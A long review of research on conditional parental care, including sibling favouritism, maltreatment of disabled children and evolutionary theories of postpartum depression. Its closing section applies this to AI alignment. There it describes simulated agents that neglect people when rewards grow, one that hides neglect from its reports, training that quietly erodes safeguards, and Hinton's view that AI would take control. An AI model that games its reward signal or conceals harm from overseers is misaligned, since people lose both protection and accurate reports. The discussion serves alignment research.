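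Programmes that improve some children's health give clearer evidence, since parents did not choose which children would benefit. *The effects of a nutrient supplementation intervention in Ghana on parents' investments*, a follow-up to a trial of nutritional supplements, found very little evidence that parents changed the breastfeeding, health care, education or paternal financial support they gave to the treated child or its siblings. It also cites a study from Tanzania in which mothers reinforced the advantage of children who had benefited from an iodine programme before birth by breastfeeding them for longer.

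*Health at birth, parental investments, and academic outcomes* found that parents in Chile compensated for poor health at birth, but not between twins. The paper suggests that investment in one child also reaches its siblings. If a father reads to the weaker twin, the stronger one usually listens too, so comparing the twins could miss his effort entirely.

Parents may also compensate for a child's disadvantage in one respect and reinforce it in another, as Conti, Heckman and colleagues (2011) proposed in a study of Chinese twins. In the published version (2015), they compared twins in pairs where only one had had a serious health problem before the age of three. Over the previous year, parents had spent 305 yuan more on that twin's health and 182 yuan less on its education. A researcher who looked only at education spending would have concluded that the parents favoured the healthy twin,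 although they spent more in total on the other.

### Favourites

Parents' preferences also depend on a child's personality. Stahle's *Decoding Favoritism* describes a 2025 meta-analysis by Alex Jensen and McKell Jorgensen-Wells of data on 19,469 people. Parents slightly favoured daughters, and children who were conscientious or agreeable. BYU's *Do parents really have a favorite child?* adds that younger siblings generally got more favourable treatment, while older ones got more freedom.

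These preferences are hard to explain as parents investing more in children with better prospects. Parents may favour an agreeable child simply because it is easier to live with and care for. A slight average preference for daughters cannot test Trivers and Willard's theory, which predicts that parents in good condition will favour sons and those in poor condition will favour daughters. Much of this research also concerns warmth, conflict and control, which may have little to do with which child gets food or medicine.

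Favouritism may shape a child's character as well as result from it. *Parental Differential Warmth, Hostility, and Sibling Differences in Internalizing and Externalizing Behavior* combined 13 samples and linked being treated less favourably than a sibling to having more behaviour problems than that sibling. Parents may become less warm towards a difficult child, but a lack of warmth may also make a child difficult. Moilanen and Pennanen, in *"Mother's Child" and "Father's Child" Among Twins*, followed 234 pairs of Finnish twins and found that mothers' favourites had learned to speak earlier and more often led the pair. Parents filled in the questionnaires when the twins were at least two, and by then a favourite might already have been talking more because its mother talked to it more.

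### Disability and maltreatment

Disabled children suffer more abuse and neglect than other children. *Global estimates of violence against children with disabilities* (Fang and colleagues, 2022), a review of 98 studies, estimated that nearly a third of disabled children had experienced violence, and that their odds of experiencing it were about twice those of other children. A 2012 review by Jones and colleagues put the odds at three to four times as high. These figures include violence by people outside the family, such as bullying by other children, so they overstate the violence attributable to parents.

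*Maltreatment Risk Among Children With Disabilities* (2017), by Maclean and colleagues, used official records of more than 500,000 children in Western Australia. Disabled children made up 10.4 per cent of the population but 25.9 per cent of those with an allegation of maltreatment, so they were about three times as likely as other children to have one. After adjustment for family circumstances, the risk was still higher for children with intellectual disabilities, mental health problems or conduct disorder (persistent aggression and rule-breaking). Children with Down syndrome, birth defects or cerebral palsy had about the same risk as children without a disability.

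If parents withdrew care mainly because a child had poor reproductive prospects, Down syndrome should be among the conditions with the highest risk. It is usually obvious at or soon after birth, and few people who have it become parents. The risk is not raised for children with Down syndrome, which counts against that explanation. However, some of their parents learned of the condition during pregnancy and decided to continue, so these parents are an unusually committed group. The risk is higher for children with conduct disorder, which suggests that daily strain matters more than a child's prospects.

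Abuse can also cause disability. Shaking a baby can damage its brain, severe neglect can delay speech, and years of violence at home can produce behaviour later diagnosed as conduct disorder. If a study records both the disability and the abuse at age ten, researchers cannot tell which came first. They can reduce this problem by looking separately at conditions present from conception, such as Down syndrome.

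Official records can overstate or understate the link between disability and maltreatment. Disabled children see more doctors, therapists and social workers, who may notice and report abuse that would go unseen in another family. Parents can also neglect a disabled child in ways that don't arise with a healthy one, such as missing physiotherapy sessions. But a child who cannot speak cannot report a beating, and staff may attribute the bruises to falls.

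Even where parents are responsible, the failure may begin with a lack of services. A mother who lifts a heavy child several times a night, has no respite care and has given up her job is short of sleep, help and money. Care in such a family is conditional in that it depends on circumstances. But neglect there looks more like a breakdown under strain than an evolved decision to give up on the child, and better services might prevent it.

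Many families give a disabled child far more than they give its siblings. Romley and colleagues (2017) estimated that relatives of 5.6 million American children with special health needs provided 1.5 billion hours of health care at home a year, about five hours a week for each child. Some parents care for a disabled son or daughter for decades, with no prospect of grandchildren from that child. Their care makes sense if it comes from an attachment that, once formed, does not depend on whether the child will reproduce.

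### Small differences and parents' motives

We can infer little about what a particular parent wants from an average difference between siblings. Suppose 100 families each have one child of low birth weight and one of normal weight, and 80 of the low-weight children and 85 of the normal-weight children get all their check-ups. Perhaps 95 families treated both children alike and five took only the normal-weight child to every check-up. Or 20 might have done this for only the normal-weight child and 15 for only the low-weight child. The averages are the same in both cases, but seven times as many families treated their children differently in the second.

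An average of zero can be just as misleading. Hsin found no overall effect of birth weight on the time mothers spent with their children, but opposite tendencies among mothers with more and less education. Parents may also treat their children differently and still love them equally. The Chinese parents who spent more on one twin's health and more on the other's schooling may have wanted both to do well.

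The American differences are also small partly because less is at stake when parents choose between their children. A parent who misses one child's check-up seldom does so to keep another alive. The results from rural India suggest that parents who divide their care almost equally in a safe place might divide it less equally where more children die.

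## Clinical studies: postpartum depression and social support

Depression can make a mother less responsive to her baby, and some researchers think natural selection favoured it partly for that reason. Postpartum depression is a depressive episode that begins around or after a birth. Its symptoms include sadness, loss of interest, guilt, exhaustion and sometimes thoughts of suicide. Under the main American diagnostic manual, it must begin in pregnancy or within four weeks of the birth, but many researchers count any episode in the first year.

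Postpartum depression differs from the "baby blues", a low mood that affects 40 to 80 per cent of mothers a few days after birth, according to *Postpartum Depression* (Sadeghi-Bahmani, Mikoteit and Brand, 2026). The blues usually pass within two weeks. Postpartum psychosis is more dangerous but far rarer, affecting one or two mothers in every thousand. It usually begins within two weeks of the birth and causes delusions, hallucinations or mania that need emergency treatment.

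Estimates of postpartum depression rates vary widely. Myers, Burger and Johns (2016), in *Postnatal depression and reproductive success in modern, low-fertility contexts*, cite an average of 13 per cent of mothers. Bridgers and Fox (2024), in *Lonely, stressed-out moms*, give 17.7 per cent for mood and anxiety disorders around birth, with national rates from 3 per cent in Singapore to 38 per cent in Chile. Most studies use the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, a ten-question survey scored from 0 to 30. A score of 12 or 13 suggests depression, but there is no sharp break at that point, and the survey alone cannot diagnose it.

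### Hagen's hypothesis

In *The functions of postpartum depression*, the anthropologist Edward Hagen (1999) started from the premise that poor support or illness in the infant can shift a mother's decision from rearing the infant to giving it up. He proposed that low mood makes her aware of these problems and leads her to give the infant less care. He compared low mood to physical pain, which makes people stop doing something that is injuring them.

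The comparison with pain leaves two facts unexplained. Hagen acknowledges in *Does Postpartum Depression Serve an Evolutionary Purpose?* that few depressed parents abandon their newborns. Severe depression also brings weight loss, fatigue and a loss of interest in almost everything, which would have harmed a mother in ways unrelated to the baby.

To explain both, *Depression as bargaining* (Hagen 2002) compares severe depression to a strike. A mother who cannot leave her baby without being punished by her partner or relatives can still give less care until they offer more help. In an invented example, her care alone would raise the baby's chance of survival by 0.3, but she would have 0.5 fewer later children. With the father's help, the baby's chance would rise by 0.4 and she would have only 0.2 fewer later children. If he helped, the father would have 0.2 fewer children with other women,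 and he does not expect to father her later children.

| | Mother's net gain | Father's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| She rears the baby alone | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| She gives up the baby | 0 | 0 |
| She rears it with his help | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The father does best if the mother keeps caring for the baby alone, but he would rather help than lose the baby, so he has a reason to help only if he believes she might stop. A mother who meant to continue anyway could also threaten to stop, so words may not convince him. Symptoms of depression that also harm her are harder to fake. If he expected to father her later children too, he would share her loss and have a reason to help without bargaining.

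### What would separate a strategy from an illness

The main alternative is that postpartum depression is an illness. *Postpartum Depression: Current Status and Possible Identification Using Biomarkers* describes the stress-vulnerability model, in which the stress of new parenthood causes depression in women who are genetically, hormonally or psychologically vulnerable to it. Both accounts predict more depression among mothers with little support or a sick baby, so that association is not evidence for one over the other.

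The same review covers the evolutionary models, but Hagen and Thornhill (2017) give the fullest list of tests in *Testing the psychological pain hypothesis for postnatal depression*. They would abandon their hypothesis if substantial evidence contradicted any of five predictions. They predict that symptoms should occur mainly in mothers in poor circumstances and be in proportion to the difficulty. The symptoms should also change the mother's care in ways that would once have left her with more surviving offspring, and help her learn to improve her situation. Finally, genetic differences between women should cause little variation in the mechanism that produces the symptoms.

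The bargaining hypothesis also predicts that partners and relatives will do more after a mother becomes depressed. Such an increase would be limited evidence for bargaining, because a caring partner would also do more if she broke her leg. Better evidence would be that help increases most when the partner values the child but had been holding back, and that the depression lifts once the help arrives.

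### Do partners do more?

Hagen (2002) tested the idea with questionnaires from 129 American and Canadian families with babies aged 3 to 32 weeks. Most had answered notices on parenting and postpartum depression websites. Parents with an older child rated how much childcare they had done before the pregnancy and how much they did now.

Of the 58 fathers with at least two children, 42 reported no change in how much childcare they did. Among the other 16, those with more depressed partners tended to report a larger increase (a correlation of 0.42, just short of statistical significance). Leaving out the 42 made the data suitable for the statistical test but removed most of the evidence against the prediction. In the full group, mothers' depression had no significant association with fathers' childcare. Mothers did report doing more childcare when fathers were more depressed, a significant correlation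 of 0.35 in 49 families. Neither parent's depression predicted whether the other did more housework.

Hagen also reasoned that a woman who felt unable to end an unwanted pregnancy would have to continue it but could still bargain for help. Among 45 mothers whose pregnancies were unplanned or less than fully wanted, 23 thought an abortion would have done less than the maximum damage to their relationship with their husband. Among these 23, depression rose with the expected damage (0.41). But the 22 who expected the maximum damage were no more depressed than the rest. Expected damage to relationships with parents or friends made no clear difference, contrary to another prediction.

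One result fits terminal investment. Mothers over 35 with a first baby were less depressed than younger first-time mothers, as Hagen predicted for women with few births ahead of them and no other children. But the study had only nine such mothers, and they may have been less depressed simply because they had wanted a baby for longer.

Hagen and Thornhill describe the later evidence on fathers as mixed. In a revised version of the theory, depression reveals how much each parent values the child, so a father who values the child little would not help more. That refinement is reasonable, but it makes the theory compatible with fathers helping more and with fathers not helping more. To test the revised theory, researchers would have to measure how fathers feel about the baby before the depression begins, and Hagen and Thornhill call for studies that do this.

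### Support and symptoms

The link between poor circumstances and depression is better established. Hagen and Thornhill reanalysed 642 births from the survey by Myers and colleagues, counting risk factors such as birth complications, an unhealthy baby and little help from the father. Mothers' depression scores averaged 5.9 for births with no risk factors and 11.1 for births with at least five.

Scores varied widely around the average, ranging from 0 to 27 among the 73 births with four risk factors. Hagen and Thornhill suggest that the survey missed other hardships, such as domestic violence, and it probably did. But if unmeasured hardship could always be used to explain a mother whose depression did not match her circumstances, no such mother could count as evidence against the theory.

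Depressed women may also see their support as worse than it is, or drive people away, but evidence suggests that this does not fully explain the link between low support and depression. Hagen cites studies in which women who were not depressed during pregnancy, but expected little support, were more likely to become depressed afterwards. Events that a person cannot have caused, such as a relative's death, also predict depression in general.

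The causes of postpartum depression do not seem to be specific to having a newborn. Smith, in *Psychological pain and life history*, found that poverty, illness and having no partner predicted depression about equally well in American women of reproductive age whether or not they had recently given birth. Smith takes this to support using postpartum depression as a model of depression in general. It gives less support to the idea that postpartum depression evolved to regulate investment in a new baby, since the same hardships predict depression about as well when there is no new baby to give up.

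### Depression and later births

Myers and colleagues asked 306 women past menopause, mostly in Britain, to recall their mood after each birth. Women whose answers indicated depression after the first birth had 2.08 children on average, compared with 2.35 for the others. Women depressed after both of their first two births had 71 to 76 per cent lower odds of having a third child, depending on the other factors included in the analysis. If depression saves a mother's resources for other children, women who had been depressed might be expected to have more children than the others.

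Hagen and Thornhill reply that Myers and colleagues tested a different hypothesis from theirs. They propose that every woman has the capacity for postpartum depression and that only poor circumstances trigger it, so comparing depressed women with others partly compares women in bad circumstances with women in good ones. Circumstances tend to persist from one birth to the next, and hardship could explain the depressed women's smaller families. Stopping at two children might also be a way to invest more in them.

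Myers, Burger and Johns (2017), in *Reply to Hagen and Thornhill*, looked at 83 women whose circumstances had been poor at the first birth and improved by the second. If depression after the first birth had brought mothers extra help, it should have made a third child more likely. Instead, it reduced the odds of a third child by 70 per cent. For example, if half the women without depression had a third child, about 23 per cent of those with it would.

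This is a fairer test, but the estimate is imprecise and compatible with a reduction of 11 to 90 per cent. The women also had contraception, so those who dreaded another depression could choose not to have another child. The results count against a reproductive benefit in modern Britain, but they leave open whether depression helped ancestral mothers, who lost many infants and had much less control over whether they conceived again. The survey also did not measure whether the children of depressed mothers got more or less care.

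### Genes, hormones and drugs

Genetic differences account for an estimated 25 to 54 per cent of the variation in postpartum depression. This is awkward for a theory in which all women have much the same mechanism and circumstances determine who becomes depressed. Hagen and Thornhill reply that genes may affect how sensitive a woman is to stress, or how much hardship she meets, rather than whether she has the mechanism. Everyone can feel pain, for instance, but people inherit different thresholds for it. They also note that the heritability of schizophrenia exceeds 80 per cent, but this does not show that 54 per cent is low enough to fit their prediction.

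Some women seem unusually sensitive to the hormonal changes of birth. In an experiment published in 2000, Miki Bloch and colleagues gave 16 non-pregnant women hormones to imitate pregnancy, then withdrew the hormones. Five of the eight women with a history of postpartum depression developed marked mood symptoms, compared with none of the eight without that history. None of the women had a new baby whose care they could bargain over with a partner, so hormones alone can evidently bring on low mood in susceptible women.

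Hagen has argued that depression in fathers is strong evidence against a purely hormonal cause, since fathers do not go through the hormonal changes that mothers do. It does show that a parent can become depressed without those changes, but mothers may still have an additional cause that fathers lack.

Drugs based on the same hormones also work. Zuranolone is a pill that enhances the brain's main system for calming nerve cells. It is related to allopregnanolone, which the body makes from progesterone. Sadeghi-Bahmani and colleagues report that its benefits appear by the third day and last at least 40 days. In a 2023 trial of 196 women with severe postpartum depression, depression scores on a 52-point scale fell by 15.6 points after two weeks of zuranolone and by 11.6 points after a placebo.

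A symptom can be useful even if a drug relieves it. Painkillers relieve the pain of a broken ankle, for example, though that pain keeps the person from walking on it. The hormones and the drug concern the proximate explanation of depression (how it arises in the body), whereas Hagen's hypothesis concerns the ultimate one (why it evolved). Drug trials could help test his bargaining hypothesis if researchers recorded what partners did. If partners help because of the symptoms, they should help less once the drug has removed those symptoms.

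### Harm to mother and child

Children of depressed mothers tend to develop somewhat less well. On its own, this is a weak objection to the idea that postpartum depression is a strategy for reducing parental investment, because we would expect such a strategy to harm the child who gets less. Hagen and Thornhill add that a sick or difficult baby may have caused the depression, or that hardship may have caused both the depression and the poorer development.

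The harm depression does to the mother and her other children is harder to reconcile with the idea that it saves resources. Myers and colleagues note that depression makes it harder for a woman to look after herself and her older children. In their survey, about half of those depressed after a first birth were depressed again after the second. Depression also increases the risk of suicide, and a mother who dies cannot use the resources she saved. Bridgers and Fox cite a Canadian study of 206 women who died during pregnancy or in the period after birth, in which suicide or drugs were involved in nearly one death in five. Hagen and Thornhill argue that in small societies of relatives, people who survive a suicide attempt often win concessions. Even so, the benefit to survivors would have to outweigh the loss from fatal attempts.

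Depression also lasts beyond the baby's first year in many women. Hagen and Thornhill reply that this happened to about 50 per cent of mothers in studies of patients but only 30 per cent in community studies, and that women who stay depressed often face continuing hardship.

Women with devoted partners and healthy babies also become depressed. These cases may be false alarms, like allergies in an immune system that is useful on the whole. An alarm that often goes off needlessly can still be worth having if each false alarm does much less harm than a missed danger would. But an episode that lasts for months and worsens the care of a healthy child does serious harm, so the theory needs an estimate of how often such false alarms occur and how much harm they do.

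### Trials of added support

Trials that assign support to mothers at random can establish whether it prevents postpartum depression, which surveys cannot do. In Ontario, Cindy-Lee Dennis and colleagues (2009) recruited 701 new mothers whose scores on the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale put them at high risk. They offered half of the mothers regular telephone calls from a volunteer who had recovered from postpartum depression. Twelve weeks after the birth, 14 per cent of these mothers scored above 12 on the scale, compared with 25 per cent of those who received usual care.

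Support can also help women who are already depressed. In a Scottish trial that Jeni Holden and colleagues published in 1989, health visitors (nurses who call on families at home) gave women weekly counselling. Eighteen of the 26 women who received counselling recovered, compared with nine of the 24 who received none.

Practical help was less effective in Sheffield, England, where Jane Morrell and colleagues (2000) studied 623 mothers. Half were offered up to ten visits in the first month, each lasting up to three hours, from a support worker who could help with the house and the baby. Their depression scores were no better than the other mothers' at six weeks or six months.

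Under Hagen's hypothesis, we would expect the opposite pattern, because a worker in the house reduces the work of rearing a child and telephone calls do not. But the Sheffield mothers were not selected for being at risk, so most had little depression to prevent, and a month of paid visits is a poor cue that relatives will help for years. A sympathetic caller might also encourage a woman to ask her family for more help. A trial that offered both kinds of support to mothers at equal risk would be a better comparison.

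Even if practical help greatly reduced postpartum depression, the depression could still be an illness that stress makes worse. To test the bargaining explanation, researchers would also have to track the mother's care for the baby and her partner's contribution, and show that the depression lifted because the terms on which she was caring for the baby had improved.

### Is it a modern condition?

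Hagen's hypothesis implies that ancestral mothers became depressed when they lacked support. On the mismatch account, they rarely lacked it, and depression was uncommon. Depression would then have become widespread as a by-product of the isolation of modern motherhood, for which human mothers did not evolve. The mismatch account follows from Hrdy's argument that mothers have long relied on helpers.

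In *Multi-disciplinary perspectives on post-partum depression* (1983), Stern and Kruckman noted that many societies set aside a period after birth in which the mother rests in seclusion, relatives take over her work, and rituals or gifts recognise her new status. They suggested that depression among American mothers might result from the lack of such customs.

Bridgers and Fox emphasise lack of help, lack of experience with babies and short gaps between births. Among the Efe, foragers of central Africa, a baby has an average of 14 carers in its first days. In camp, Aka babies under five months spend less than 40 per cent of their time in their mothers' arms and change hands about seven times an hour. Many women in rich countries have hardly held a baby before having their own. The argument about spacing is weaker, because the median gap between American births is 33 to 38 months, which overlaps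 with the 36 to 48 months among the foragers they list, and because spacing cannot explain depression after a first baby.

The account predicts low rates of postpartum depression where mothers still have plenty of help, but the evidence does not show this clearly. Bina (2008), in *The Impact of Cultural Factors Upon Postpartum Depression*, found that some studies report low rates in cultures that strongly support new mothers, while others report similar rates across cultures. *Postnatal mental distress in relation to the sociocultural practices of childbirth* reports that rates in sub-Saharan Africa are comparable to those in rich countries, although most of the studies took place in cities, where the old customs may have weakened. Another review, *Who wolde wene, or who wolde suppose*, reports an average above 20 per cent in poorer countries and about 10 per cent in richer ones. Bridgers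 and Fox suggest that some countries have lost the old networks of help without yet gaining paid leave and nurseries. Hunger, illness and infant deaths could also explain the higher rates.

Foragers should provide the clearest test. Sadeghi-Bahmani and colleagues state that postpartum depression is much rarer among hunter-gatherers such as the Hadza of Tanzania. But in *Postpartum Maternal Mood Among Hadza Foragers of Tanzania*, Herlosky, Benyshek and colleagues (2019) found unhappiness after birth at levels similar to or higher than those in low- and middle-income countries generally. They interviewed only 23 women, so each mother changes the rate by more than four percentage points. Their scale, which was designed in Edinburgh, may also pick up pain or worry about a baby's survival. The result still counts against the claim that foraging life protects mothers, particularly because the women's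 symptoms were not associated with how much support they had.

Depressive symptoms were associated with poor sleep among the Hadza mothers, and also among mothers in a much larger study in Finland. For *Postpartum depression and mother–offspring conflict over maternal investment*, Gunst, Sundén and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,598 mothers six months after birth. Mothers whose babies woke more at night slept worse, and those who slept worse had more symptoms.

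Gunst and colleagues interpret this as parent–offspring conflict. A baby who exhausts its mother may delay the birth of a sibling, and her depression may be a response that limits what the baby can take. Mothers who breastfed more had fewer symptoms, though the researchers had expected frequent breastfeeding to add to the strain. Lost sleep lowers most people's mood, so depression could be a by-product of a baby's waking. Depressed mothers may also notice or remember more of the waking. Gunst and colleagues propose following families for longer to test whether babies who wake more often wait longer for a sibling.

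## Parental care as a template for AI: what conditional care implies

In August 2025, Hinton called for AI with "maternal instincts". He argues that a baby and its mother are our only example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, as people would have to do with AI. He wanted the instincts to counter AI's drive to get more control (Rogelberg, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*, 2025). By October 2026 he was presenting them as part of a broader plan. In a lecture in Vienna, he also called for regulation and for carefully chosen training data, so that a system first learns what good behaviour is (News.at, *Nobelpreisträger Hinton*, 2026). In Tenerife the same week, he questioned whether a drive to protect people would last in systems that can change their own code (EconoTimes, *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect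 People*, 2026).

### The conditionality objection

Real mothers sometimes stop caring for an infant, and their reasons for stopping suggest an objection to Hinton's proposal:

1. Parental care evolved because parents who gave it left more copies of their genes.
2. Care did not always have this effect, so selection tied it to cues such as hunger, a weak infant or absent kin.
3. An AI system built on the pattern of parental care would have its care tied to cues in the same way.
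4. Sooner or later, some of those cues would turn against people.
5. The system would then withdraw its care.

Biologists would accept the first premise. The second is well supported for some cues in some species, but not every failure of care is an evolved response. Abusive macaque mothers do not single out infants with poor prospects, and some women who kill a newborn seem to act in panic. The objection does not depend on whether these failures evolved, because a system that copied a mechanism prone to breakdown would also be unreliable.

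The fourth premise needs closer examination because some conditions on care are harmless or even necessary. A mother feeds a hungry baby and lets a full one sleep, and care that ignored the baby's state would be of little use. The dangerous conditions are those that concern the carer's own situation, such as her hunger or other opportunities, and those that lead her to give up on an infant because it offers too little in return. Hinton's proposal therefore requires care that varies with what people need but not with what the AI system stands to gain.

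The third premise is the weakest, because "built on the pattern of parental care" can mean at least three things.

### Three meanings of "template"

An engineer who copied the mechanism of parental care might also copy its conditions. Hunger can make virgin female mice attack pups, and an AI system with an equivalent input, such as a shortage of computing power that weakened its protection of people, would behave as the objection predicts. Nobody proposes to build such an input, and a designer who understood the mechanism could leave it out. But any system with tasks of its own needs some rule for what to give up when it cannot do everything, and if designers do not write that rule, training will probably produce one.

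Hinton seems instead to want to copy only the devotion. The system would have an attached mother's concern for her child, but would keep it in circumstances where mothers lose theirs. The third premise is then false, since the evolutionary history of mothers does not constrain a system that did not evolve. Devoted adoptive parents and parents who care for a disabled son or daughter for decades come close to this ideal.

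However, this reading also weakens the case for the proposal, which relies on mothers as proof that a powerful being can reliably serve a weak one. Mothers are devoted in most cases, but the exceptions become more common when conditions are bad. Their example is not evidence that anyone can produce the devotion without the exceptions.

The third possibility is to copy the process that produced maternal love. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, and love for infants helped them do so. AI developers similarly use behaviour they can measure, such as answers that people rate highly, as a proxy for the care they want. They reward that behaviour and get whatever dispositions earned the reward. The resulting system's care might depend on conditions that happened to hold during training, though these would not be the cues that a mother's care depends on.

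Suppose developers train a system on 10,000 situations, and protecting a person conflicts with the system's task in only ten of them. A system that always protects people and one that protects them only when its task is not at risk will behave identically in the other 9,990. Even if the second system fails to protect people in all ten conflicts, it scores only 0.1 per cent lower, so training does little to favour the first. The objection is strongest under this third meaning, because developers already train models on proxies and may not know which conditions the resulting behaviour depends on.

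### Does it matter why care evolved?

The main reply to the objection is that a mother values her child for its own sake, whatever selection favored. Nisa, the !Kung woman who lost all five of her children, grieved for them rather than for lost copies of her genes. This reply answers the cruder objection that maternal love is really self-interest, but not the version above, which concerns the circumstances in which love develops and what a parent does when it conflicts with something else. A mother who loves her children for their own sake may still feel little for a newborn who arrives when she is exhausted and alone, or spend her last money on the child she is more likely to save.

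If mothers give up newborns most easily before attachment forms, an AI's care might also be most fragile early in training. That would be somewhat encouraging, because developers can still keep the system from acting in the world at that stage. They would need a way to tell when its care had become firm, and good behaviour during training would not be enough to establish this, as the example of the 10,000 situations shows.

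Writers on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early debate about AI safety, have long argued about what evolution implies for AI. In *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that organisms carry out behaviours that helped their ancestors to reproduce, and do not pursue reproduction as a goal. That supports the reply about mothers, but Yudkowsky later drew a pessimistic conclusion from the same fact. *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that training a system hard on one measure does not make it value that measure, because selection shaped humans for inclusive fitness alone and they still invented contraception. A system rewarded for care might therefore come to value something that only coincided with care during training.

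Alex Turner and Quintin Pope took a more hopeful view in *Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment* (2022). They recommended studying how individual people come to care about others during their lives, because this happens so often that there must be a process to learn from. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope argued that selection could shape behaviour only indirectly, through genes that influence how a brain learns, whereas developers adjust a model's behaviour directly.

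Pope identifies a real advantage, but developers can correct only the behaviour they see and judge accurately. The example of parents also gives Turner and Pope mixed support. Most people come to love their children, but this process fails more often among mothers who are very young, isolated or ill. Anyone who copied it would need to know what it depends on.

### How an AI differs from a mother

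An AI system shares no genes with people, which counts against both the objection to using parental care as a model for AI and the proposal itself. The system has no genetic interest in giving up on people whose prospects are poor. But it also lacks the relatedness that led selection to favour maternal care, so people have to create that care and maintain it. If companies copy and develop whichever systems earn the most, care will persist only as long as customers or regulators reward it, and they may reward systems that only appear to care.

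An AI has no other offspring to lose by caring for people, which counts mainly against the objection. But its own tasks could compete with people as other offspring would. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports Hinton's example of a system told to reduce carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that getting rid of people is the best method, while a really smart one would realise that the request was meant to give people a better world. Hinton thinks that even a very benevolent system would push people aside when its mission required it, and that a much more intelligent one would often take control simply to get things done.

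Billions of people might depend on one AI system, which makes rare failures far more serious. The lower of the two abandonment rates from the St Petersburg hospital was 27.8 per 10,000. At that rate, a system responsible for a billion people would fail nearly 2.8 million of them. Copies of the same model could also all fail in response to the same cue, whereas mothers mostly fail one at a time. But software can answer many people at once, so it has less reason than a mother short of milk to favour one dependant over another. That advantage would shrink if computing power, electricity or medicine ran short.

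Relatives, neighbours and courts can help a mother and punish her if she harms her child. Nobody could do the same to a system more powerful than all of them, which supports the objection. But outsiders do not always protect children, and have pressed Ache mothers and unmarried women in Italy to give up their babies. People can still supervise AI for now. Ma reports that Hinton wants independent evaluators to test models and compares good regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes.

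The objection does not mention a further difference, which is that babies grow up, and much of good parenting consists of helping them to manage alone. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) discusses an argument by the writer Brian Christian that AI research has been moving towards a caregiving relationship. Christian warns that powerful systems might spoil us. A good carer sometimes acts against what someone wants now for the sake of their longer-term good, and tries to strengthen their ability to choose. A system could therefore fail people without withdrawing its care, by doing so much for them that they lost the ability to look after themselves. It could also override their wishes and justify this as being for their own good.

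### Care as one weighted term

A simple calculation shows the difference between copying a mother's devotion and copying her trade-offs. Suppose a system scores each action by the reward it earns minus a weight, *w*, times the harm the action does to people. It can help someone in danger and earn a reward of 2, or ignore that person, do 1 unit of harm and earn a reward of *r*. If *w* is 10, helping scores 2 and ignoring the person scores *r* − 10, so the system ignores the person when *r* is greater than 12.

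| Weight on harm | Reward at which the system stops helping, if harm is certain | The same, if it puts the chance of harm at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 102 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 1,002 | 52 |

A larger weight on harm raises the reward needed to make the system abandon people, but a large enough reward will still do it. The last column shows that a system with the same weight will also abandon people for a much smaller reward if it underestimates the danger to them.

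The system in this example cares about people in the sense that it gives up some of its own reward to protect them. No one has given it a cue for hunger or absent kin, but its care is still conditional in the way the objection describes, because it weighs care against reward on a single scale.

### Balogh's simulated worlds

Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, studied this competition in small simulated worlds. In the main one, a few people sometimes become thirsty, and the system has two steps to give water to anyone who asks. It earns a reward of 3 as thanks for giving water, and can earn a separate reward by working on its own task. In some versions the water may be poisoned, and the system must then replace it before serving anyone. One neural network, which Balogh calls the mother, teaches another, the child, to judge how acceptable each action is for the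 people affected. The mother then leaves.

Balogh first tried a fixed penalty for harm, which works like the weighted term above. With penalties of 1, 10 and 1,000, the child did better by neglecting the thirsty person once its own task was worth more than 4, 13 and 1,003, respectively. A fixed penalty is enough only if the child's own values have a known limit. For example, if they always lie between −10 and 10, a penalty above 20 protects people.

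The next attempt was a multiplicative gate, which multiplies the whole value of a harmful action, including the reward the child expects afterwards, by a number *g* between 0 and 1. A gate of 0.95 removes 5 per cent of that value, and a gate of 0.5 removes half. When a person needs water immediately, the child can either serve that person or do its own task, which earns a reward of *r* but has its total reduced by the gate. If *r* is large, the total for working now and continuing afterwards is about 15.5*r*, of which 14.5*r* is future reward.

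- With *g* = 0.95, neglecting the person is worth 0.95 × 15.5*r*, or about 14.7*r*. Serving the person is worth about 14.5*r* plus the thanks. Once *r* is large enough, neglect wins.
- With *g* = 0.9, neglecting the person is worth only about 14*r*, so raising *r* never makes neglect the better choice.

The threshold in this world is about 0.936. A gate above it fails if the reward for each step of the child's own task becomes large enough. A gate below it resists this but can still fail if a single harmful action carries a large enough bonus. With an ordinary task reward of 1, a gate of 0.5 fails when the bonus exceeds 36, a gate of 0.01 when it exceeds 3,391, and a gate of one in a million at about 34 million.

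Balogh's solution is a veto. The child rates each action for acceptability, excludes those that score below one-half, and uses its own reward only to choose among the rest. If every action would do harm, the child may choose only from those it rates least harmful. No reward can override the veto, because the child considers reward only after excluding actions. Balogh shows that other formulas can achieve the same result if they rank every permitted action above every forbidden one.

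### Results and failures

Balogh tested the veto in five runs. The child learned in a world with two people and then moved, without the mother, to one with four. The reward for its own task rose from 2 to 60. In every run, harm stayed at the lowest level possible in that world. In a separate test, three networks with learned vetoes completed 486 short episodes without any avoidable harm. Protecting people reduced these networks' own reward to about a third of what a system with no restrictions earned.

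Balogh fixed the criteria for an earlier test in advance, and the test as a whole did not pass. Two of the criteria were badly chosen, including one that demanded less harm than was possible in that world. Judged afterwards by avoidable harm, four of the five runs succeeded and one failed. The child in the failed run had learned to judge only the immediate effect of its actions. Working for one more step while the water was poisoned did no immediate harm, but it left too little time to replace the water and serve the person. In the later tests, the child therefore judged what each action would make possible or impossible afterwards.

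Training on a proxy produced the most serious failures. Balogh gave two children a new action that earned a high reward and hid neglect from the record. One child had learned what was acceptable from reports of what happened, and it hid neglect on almost every step. The reports showed no harm, but the actual rate was 22 times the unavoidable level. The other had learned from people's actual condition, and its harm stayed at the unavoidable level. This is a small but clear example of the third meaning of "template", in which a system's care follows whatever signal trained it.

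Later training can also erode care. Balogh mixed in a signal that treated every action as acceptable. At 35 per cent of the training signal, it did not change the child's decisions, but at 40 per cent the veto began to permit neglect after 27 updates. At 40 per cent and above, the child's behaviour would still have looked safe for another 129 to 535 steps, until it discovered that it could now neglect people and measurable harm appeared.

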